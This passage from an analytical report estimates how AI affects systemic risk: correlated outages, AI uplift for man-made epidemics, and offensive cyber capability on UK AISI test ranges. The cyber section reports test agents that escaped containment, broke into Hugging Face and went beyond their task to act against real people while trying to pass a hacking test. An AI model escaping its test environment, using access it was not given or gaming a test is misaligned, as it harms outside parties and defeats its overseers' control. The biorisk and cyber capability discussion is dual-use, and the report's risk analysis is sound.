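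The most direct test of whether backups fail together comes from software. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of programs vote on the output. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all five, that share was below 30 per cent. But in a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate human teams also often failed on the same inputs. The effect of AI is therefore only the difference between how often AI-written programs fail together and how often human-written ones do.

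A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often.

Some results are more encouraging. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found that the correlations between models in which problems they solved were 0.38 to 0.65, low enough for a mixture of models to be more robust than any one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants were making the style of programs in online contests more uniform, but that approaches to the problems stayed varied.

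Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to the popular comparison with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. They consider decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using one algorithm makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their caution also applies to essential services, because two hospitals using the same model may never ask it the same question, whereas identical maize plants are all exposed to the same fungus. Shared errors become dangerous when many operators face the same unusual event, such as a storm that threatens several power grids, and act on the same bad advice without checking it. The experiments are good evidence that a second AI model is a weaker backup than it seems, but they don't show how often that would matter.

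### Shared providers and outages

Models that never make the same mistake can still fail at the same time if they run on the same equipment. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), specialised chips are the most concentrated layer. Cloud computing is also highly concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding just over 60 per cent of the world market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. A chip shortage would mostly slow expansion, but a cloud failure can interrupt services immediately.

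Several outages in 2025 showed these dependencies. On 10 June, a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours. On 20 October, an error in Amazon's automated system for managing internet addresses disrupted banks, messaging apps and AI services for about 15 hours. On 18 November, an oversized file crashed much of the network run by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. ChatGPT and its competitor Claude both became unavailable to many users, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other might have lost both. Engineers restored most of Cloudflare's traffic in about three hours, and none of these outages led to a wider breakdown.

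Governments can also interrupt access. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that the American administration at one point restricted Anthropic's Mythos model to US nationals. If foreign power companies had depended on the model, they would all have lost access at the same time, even if the computers running it were working.

### What financial regulators have found

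Finance is a useful test case because regulators already track which companies banks depend on. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board found that financial firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions. It also cited a paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings, which suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT for outages to affect markets.

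Use has since grown. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of respondents in the financial sector reported using AI agents, though 29 per cent were only running pilots. These figures show how many respondents use agents, but not how much they depend on them. A bank that uses an agent to approve payments depends on it far more than one that uses it to summarise meetings.

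Officials are most worried about dependence on a few suppliers. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank the features of AI that could worsen financial crises, putting the difficulty of monitoring AI first, followed by concentration among providers, similarity between models and excessive trust. They also describe how failures could spread between sectors, for example if a faulty AI system in a power grid or telephone network paralysed digital payments. European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that financial firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology, as Martin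 (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

These findings show that the dependencies exist, but how dangerous they are is still a matter of judgement. Shared models may not make markets move together. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which agents based on language models were less coordinated than some other AI systems, but also less predictable.

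### Whether people can still manage without AI

An AI outage does little harm if people can do the work themselves. Manheim notes that organisations discard old equipment and lose old techniques as experienced workers leave. Workers who stay can also lose skills. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

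The clinics did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the fall is real, it appeared within months, much faster than staff turnover. But the doctors could still do the work. A hospital is worse off if nobody remembers how to run a pharmacy or allocate beds without the system, and there is little evidence on how common that is.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

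The best-documented recent example of correlated failure came from a defective software update, not a faulty AI model. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to Windows computers running its software, and they began to crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, because organisations with important systems were the most likely to buy the software to protect themselves from attack.

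The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. About 97 per cent of the affected computers were running again six days later.

The failure did not spread, partly because the faulty file could not copy itself from one computer to another. Macs, Linux computers and machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected. Power and telephone networks kept working, so technicians could travel, talk to one another and look up the repair. Many organisations also went back to older methods, such as handwritten boarding passes and paper medical records. In Manheim's terms, the outage had a shared cause but no chain reaction, and people could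 still return to simpler systems.

A failure at an AI provider might be easier to repair, because the company could restore an earlier version of the model for everyone at once. Until then, its customers could not fix the model themselves. An error in the model's advice could also be harder to catch than a computer that will not start. For example, a model that recommends slightly wrong doses might mislead thousands of people before anyone noticed.

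The CrowdStrike case is strong evidence that one company's mistake can disrupt many essential services on the same day, but very weak evidence about the chance of collapse. If one widespread outage in 500 ended in catastrophe, the world would have had a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving this one. If ten in 500 did, the chance would still have been 98 per cent. The difference matters over the long run, because in the earlier illustrative table, moving from the lower rate of catastrophe to the higher one would raise background risk from 0.20 to 0.29 per cent a year.

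### Redundancy, competition and better detection

Manheim concedes that modern computer networks are not fragile in the way he describes, because engineers designed them to keep working when components fail. He sees this as an exception that took deliberate effort, and points out that engineers plan for the faults they expect. A network that copes easily with a severed cable may still cope badly with an error that its operators send to every machine.

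Competition can help if customers can switch providers. The FSB notes that organisations can store open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. A hospital could keep a small one for when its main provider fails. The backup might be less capable and share some of the main model's errors, but it would keep working during a cloud outage.

AI could also make weaknesses easier to see than Manheim assumes. Banks already use it to detect unusual activity, and engineers could use it to search contracts and software for suppliers that several systems share. The FSB's guidance of October 2026 lists a reduced ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A fair comparison therefore has to count the failures that AI prevents, including those from deliberate attacks. It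 also has to allow for the concentration that existed before AI, when most offices already ran Windows.

### Why safety spending can make failures rarer but larger

Manheim warns that moderate spending on safety can add to the danger. Organisations usually fix the failures they have seen. As failures become rarer, people stop preparing for them and connect more systems to the one that seems reliable, so more systems fail when it does. Companies also have limited reason to spend enough to prevent this, because a company can lose no more than its own value, however much its collapse harms others.

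Suppose a hospital's AI system fails for one day every year, so staff keep paper forms and know how to use them. Better engineering then reduces failures to one every twenty years. The hospital throws away the forms and connects its pharmacy and ambulances to the system, and the next failure lasts twenty days. The average is still one day a year, but a week's stock of medicines, which would have covered any of the short outages, runs out before the long one ends.

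This outcome is avoidable. Airline pilots rarely experience an engine failure, but they can handle one because they practise in simulators. Manheim's warning is most convincing where organisations make failures rarer without practising how to respond to them. Regular drills with the AI switched off would preserve skills and reveal hidden dependencies while the consequences were still small.

### A checklist for one essential service

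The FSB suggests indicators of how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily users could replace it. The checklist below extends these to a city's water supply and would work for a hospital or power company with small changes.

| Question | How to find out | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| What stops if the AI stops? | Switch it off during a supervised drill | Pumping or water treatment stops |
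| How long can the city wait? | Compare stored water with the time needed to restore service | Water runs out first |
| What do the main system and its backup share? | Trace the model, cloud provider, network, power supply and legal permissions of each | One failure or government order disables both |
| Do the two models make the same mistakes? | Give both the same rare emergencies | They choose the same wrong action far more often than chance would predict |
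| Can staff run the plant by hand? | Test them every year without AI | Results get worse, or only staff near retirement pass |
| Who else would fail at the same time? | Compare suppliers with neighbouring water, power and telephone companies | The companies that would send help depend on the same provider |
| Are failures becoming rarer but larger? | Record how often they happen, how long they last and how many services they affect | The number falls while the longest outage grows |

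To judge whether AI contributed to a poor result, the city would need to compare it with results from before it adopted AI, or from similar plants that have not yet adopted it.

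## How to measure the effect on the risk of man-made epidemics

Researchers have made more progress in estimating AI's effect on man-made epidemics than its effect on most other shocks. Some ask forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic with and without a particular AI capability. Others give AI models and virologists the same written test, or give beginners laboratory work and see whether AI helps them finish it. The forecasts and written tests suggest a large rise in risk, but the main laboratory trial found that AI helped beginners little.

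### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises the largest study of expert opinion, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

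The institute then asked for the same estimate, assuming AI had gained certain abilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times the baseline, if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts gave a slightly lower risk for enabling half of non-experts to make a virus than for doing well on a written test, which is strange because the first is much closer to an actual attack. The medians are therefore better evidence that experts expect the risk to rise several-fold than of the exact size of the rise.

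The experts' estimates also imply that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent on the assumption that developers kept leading models private and stopped users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and that major economies made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders.

AI had already met one of the conditions. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, compared models with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 matched a top team by April 2025. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

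The current yearly risk may be lower than the forecast of 1.5 per cent. If people who expect AI to pass a test after 2030 are asked to imagine it passing by early 2026, they may picture much faster progress in everything else too, including practical help in the laboratory. Part of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent would then reflect that imagined progress. If models pass the test without being much use to beginners, the forecast overstates the risk.

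### From test results to a yearly risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) splits the risk into parts that others can check and change. It covers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. States, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person would need separate models.

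His method has six steps:

1. Count the people with enough money and education to be relevant.
2. Estimate the share who could make a virus in a laboratory.
3. Estimate the share of those who would not be caught or stopped in some other way.
4. Estimate the share who would try in a given year.
5. Estimate the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic.
6. Estimate how many people the epidemic would kill.

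Multiplying the first five gives a yearly probability, and multiplying that by the sixth gives expected deaths. Righetti does this for three groups of people and adds the results.

He then imagines future AI that passes two thresholds. It raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The table gives his central inputs, with arrows showing the changes he thinks such AI would make.

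| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempt leads to an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

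Without AI, for example, 20 million graduates × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could succeed. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, and one attempt in five leads to an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a graduate is about 0.03 per cent. For all three groups together, the annual chance is 0.16 per cent without the AI and 1.14 per cent with it.

Righetti's published results differ slightly because he ran simulations in which each input could vary. With the AI, his estimate rises from 0.15 to about 1.0 per cent a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it.

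Most of the rise comes from the share of people who could make a virus. Changing only that row of the table would raise the total from 0.16 to 0.69 per cent, whereas changing only the share who would try would raise it to 0.20 per cent. The two effects multiply, so the risk rises most if AI makes attacks easier and this also encourages more people to attempt them.

The share of people who would try is also the main reason the estimates are so uncertain. Righetti thinks it could be ten times higher or lower than his central figure. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 graduates per million each year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1. He uses 0.03. If the share were a tenth of his figure in every group, the risk with advanced AI would be about 0.11 per cent, less than his estimate of the risk without it.

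Such an error would not change the ratio between the two results, which is about seven. The ratio is therefore more reliable than either result, though it still depends on his guess that better chances of success would double the share of graduates who try. Without that guess and the matching guess about other people, the ratio would be about four.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. They had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

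### What happened in the laboratory

An experiment can measure Righetti's first threshold. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial of this kind so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

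Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. They overestimated the benefit of AI and underestimated how difficult the work would be with or without it.

AI may still have helped a little. 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and people with AI generally got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because they chose the analysis after the trial in response to how few people had finished.

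The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. A standard calculation from the numbers who finished puts AI's effect between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. Righetti's threshold is a rise of 10 points, so those models probably did not reach it under these conditions. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

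The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, since it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. For those tasks, the combined analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If AI changed the share who could make a virus by that ratio in all three of Righetti's groups, and nothing else changed, his baseline of 0.15 per cent would become 0.20 per cent, with a range of about 0.10 to 0.35 per cent.

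The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions. The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained scientists, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

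Models have improved since then. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In their comparison, a 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had failed. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a new trial with 2026 models could find a larger benefit. Nobody appears to have published one, and beginners may not be able to follow even correct advice.

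### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Unlike the trial, written tests measure what a model knows rather than what people can do with it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists scored 22 per cent on average, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, which was better than the experts but only about half the models' own score, even though the test involved no laboratory work.

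The beginners' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which found that AI helped beginners considerably with biology problems on a computer. Some groups were small, and only ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tasks. Together with the trial, the study suggests that people lose some of AI's benefit when they ask questions and judge the answers, and lose more when they carry out the work.

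In an article for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti argues that trials may underestimate real-world risk because participants are slow to learn how to use AI and because other developers can later build better tools around a model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But neither heavier use nor more pictures predicted success at growing cells, so more practice with the same models might not have helped much. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

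Sceptics doubt that even much better advice would matter. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to succeed at many steps in a row. With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is under 1 per cent. She argues that the overall chance stays extremely low if AI helps with only some steps.

This argument works well for the chance that any one person succeeds, but less well for the change in risk. If AI raised the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent at three of the seven steps, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per cent. Most attempts would still fail, but the risk would be almost six times as high. The argument also depends on people getting only one try at each step, and the trial's participants could try as often as they liked.

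In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, more than the researchers had expected. But very few completed all the core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable barrier in 2025.

AI developers have acted while this argument continues. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) judged that AI had so far affected biological risk only marginally. The following year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Developers compare test results with risk thresholds set in advance and publish their conclusions in system cards,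 the safety reports that accompany new models. A developer's inability to rule out a danger is a reason for caution, but it does not measure how many more people could develop such weapons.

These thresholds also cover disasters much smaller than a civilisational catastrophe. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe harm. A model could therefore justify strict safeguards while having almost no effect on the background risk to civilisation.

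There is also little history to check these estimates against. Righetti cites a review that found nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. But if the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be about 90 per cent, so a decade without one would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

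### Screening, surveillance and vaccines

The experts' figure of 0.4 per cent assumed much stronger safeguards than the world has now. On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must check customers and screen orders. 王方 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that screening was previously voluntary and that the new rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The bioengineer Drew Endy called the change real progress but doubted that the responsible agency would have enough money to enforce it.

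The policy covers only buyers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some influence abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. Anyone can still download some capable models. Using 0.4 per cent as the current risk would therefore be too optimistic.

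Screening makes attacks less frequent, while surveillance and vaccines make any epidemic, natural or man-made, less likely to grow. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists a company that says its model can identify natural and engineered pathogens. It also lists a report arguing that AI can help investigators trace an attack to its source.

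These budgets, plans and a company's claim about its own product don't show how many lives AI would save in an epidemic. But we can work out how large the benefit would have to be to offset the added risk. In the earlier illustrative table, severe epidemics started at a rate of 2 per cent a year, and each had a 2 per cent chance of growing into a catastrophe. If AI raised the yearly rate to 2.6 per cent, better detection and vaccines would have to cut each epidemic's chance of becoming a catastrophe by about a quarter to keep the overall risk the same. That seems achievable in time, though attackers can use today's models before the new defences are ready.

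### A defensible net estimate

It is reasonable to think that, as of late 2026, AI has multiplied the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic killing over 100,000 people by between one and three, with 1.5 as a middle value. Applied to the experts' baseline of 0.3 per cent, this gives a yearly chance of 0.3 to 0.9 per cent, with a middle value of 0.45 per cent. The multiplier is a judgement rather than a calculated value. The trial found a ratio of about 1.3 for the core tasks and is compatible with no effect, but newer models give better advice. The forecasts of a five- to sevenfold rise assume either that a written test predicts practical help or that AI has passed thresholds that nobody has shown it has passed.

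The effect on background risk is much smaller, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from a civilisational catastrophe. Even the lower benchmark for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, is 8,000 times as many. Researchers often describe the death tolls of epidemics with a Pareto distribution, in which small events are common and huge ones rare. The chance that an epidemic past 100,000 deaths goes on to pass 800 million is then:

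(1/8,000)^a

The exponent a describes how quickly epidemics become rarer as their size increases. If a is 0.5, the chance is about 1.1 per cent, and if a is 1, it is 0.0125 per cent. Both values of a are illustrative. The table shows how many percentage points man-made epidemics would add in each case to a background risk of 0.20 per cent a year.

| Yearly chance of a man-made epidemic | Added if a = 0.5 | Added if a = 1 |
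|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.3% to 0.45% | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| Rises from 0.3% to 0.9% | 0.0067 | 0.00008 |
| Rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | 0.013 | 0.00015 |

Even the largest of these would raise background risk by only about 7 per cent, from 0.20 to 0.213 per cent a year. Helping more beginners make known viruses would therefore not come close to doubling the risk to civilisation.

In a second scenario, Righetti considers AI that helps people find much deadlier viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.3 per cent, and the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. If one in ten such epidemics became a catastrophe (an invented figure), a rise of 1 percentage point in their yearly chance would add 0.1 percentage points to background risk, half its current level. Many of the experts he interviewed thought an individual was unlikely to discover such a virus, because professional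 research groups struggle to do so. Evidence about whether AI makes finding these viruses easier for skilled teams would therefore change the estimate more than another trial with beginners.

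## How to measure the effect on cyber attack and defence

Finding a flaw in software is the first step towards either exploiting or repairing it, whereas knowing how to make a biological virus gives little protection against it. A test can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but whether people become safer depends on who finds them first and how quickly repairs reach users.

### Why a capability test is not enough

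Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, attackers need A days to build a working attack and an organisation needs R days to install the repair. The organisation is then open to attack for R − A days, or not at all if it installs the repair first. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Days until attack | Days until repair | Days open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 40 | 10 |
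| AI halves both times | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| AI helps only attackers | 3 | 40 | 37 |
| AI helps attackers greatly and defenders somewhat less | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The same model, with the same test score, could lead to any of the outcomes in the last three rows. Developers' risk thresholds do not distinguish between them. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model as Critical for cyber security based only on what it can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

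### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, where an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

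A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer version would occur about 18 per cent of the time even if the two versions were equally capable. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress because the earlier version had never finished that range.

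AISI also estimates how fast models are improving. It gives them shorter tasks, rates each by the time a human expert would need, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. At those rates, the length would grow about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year, respectively.

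Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. But within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks rated at eight hours or more.

These estimates are rough. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and six long tasks are too few to show where the newest models start to fail. But leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the finding of rapid improvement does not depend on any single model.

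AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range had no deliberate way in, unlike The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

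A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If each attempt on a real network cost the same and only one in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost $16,800, so an attacker could afford to fail often.

### How a simulation differs from a defended network

Nobody defended The Last Ones, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's security features. Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI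 intended.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than a simulation, because many contain old or forgotten machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he does not treat the test as proof that they can reliably beat a well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

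Avoiding detection is the skill that matters most against such a team, and the newest models may not have improved much at it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of evasion tests, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

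A more informative test would let a security team use the same models to defend the network. Researchers could then compare the attackers' success rate when neither side has AI with the rate when both do. This comparison would come much closer to measuring the net effect.

### AI agents that reached outside their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a test of hacking skill and were not trying to do damage.

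Poor containment was part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Weak barriers explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and called it as much a failure of alignment (the agents did not pursue what their developers intended) as a failure of security.

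AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents caused an incident without having to escape, because AISI had given them internet access. In a small number of runs, they used it to act against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI calls this one of several incidents across the sector in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended.

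The evidence therefore suggests both poor containment and a new source of shocks. If containment is the only problem, the incidents should stop once developers restrict internet access and watch tests as they run, as AISI now does. Similar incidents should occur in ordinary use, where customers give agents access to their files and accounts, if the agents' behaviour is also a problem.

The known harm from the July attack was limited. Apart from the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so outside researchers have checked only part of what happened.

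### Whether repairs can keep up with discoveries

Defenders are using the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Leading AI models found hundreds of potential flaws in government code during Project DROMOS, a British government pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In autumn 2026, AI helped to uncover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites depend on. Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* reports that governments and companies then worked on urgent updates. The discovery made the internet safer if most websites installed the updates before attackers could use the flaws, but it may have helped attackers if many were slow.

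Someone also has to confirm that each potential flaw is real, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. Volunteers do this work for much widely used software. Suppose AI tools report 100 potential flaws a month to a project whose maintainers can deal with 60. After a year, 480 reports are waiting. If half of them are correct, 240 real flaws remain unrepaired, and anyone with a similar tool could find them.

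techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's view that people cannot find and repair every flaw by hand as fast as AI can discover them. Automated repair will help, but the NCSC doesn't expect it to rescue badly designed software. It would rather have developers build software in ways that prevent whole classes of flaw.

AI companies can give defenders a head start by delaying a model's general release. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release and announced it together with a cyber security programme called Project Glasswing. But the head start is short. Haigh expects free-to-download models to have abilities like Astra's during 2027, because they have been only four to six months behind the best models. The NCSC expects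 organisations with old equipment and small budgets to fall behind and become more attractive targets.

### Measures that would settle the balance

Harm outside the laboratory reflects the efforts of both attackers and defenders. Four measures would help to show which side is gaining.

| Measure | Sign that attackers are gaining | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure to attack, and to repair | Attacks speed up more than repairs do | Nobody records the attacks that nobody notices |
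| Losses adjusted for exposure | Losses grow faster than the use of connected systems | A few huge losses can dominate the total |
| Length of outages in essential services | Outages last longer or affect more services at once | Operators may shut services down as a precaution |
| Insurance claims | Claims per policy become more frequent or larger | Insurers change their terms, and many victims have no insurance |

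The NCSC advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days, but this is a target, not a measurement. A more useful finding, also in techUK's summary, is that even state-linked intruders often exploited flaws that already had a repair available. In those cases, installing the repair sooner could have blocked that way in.

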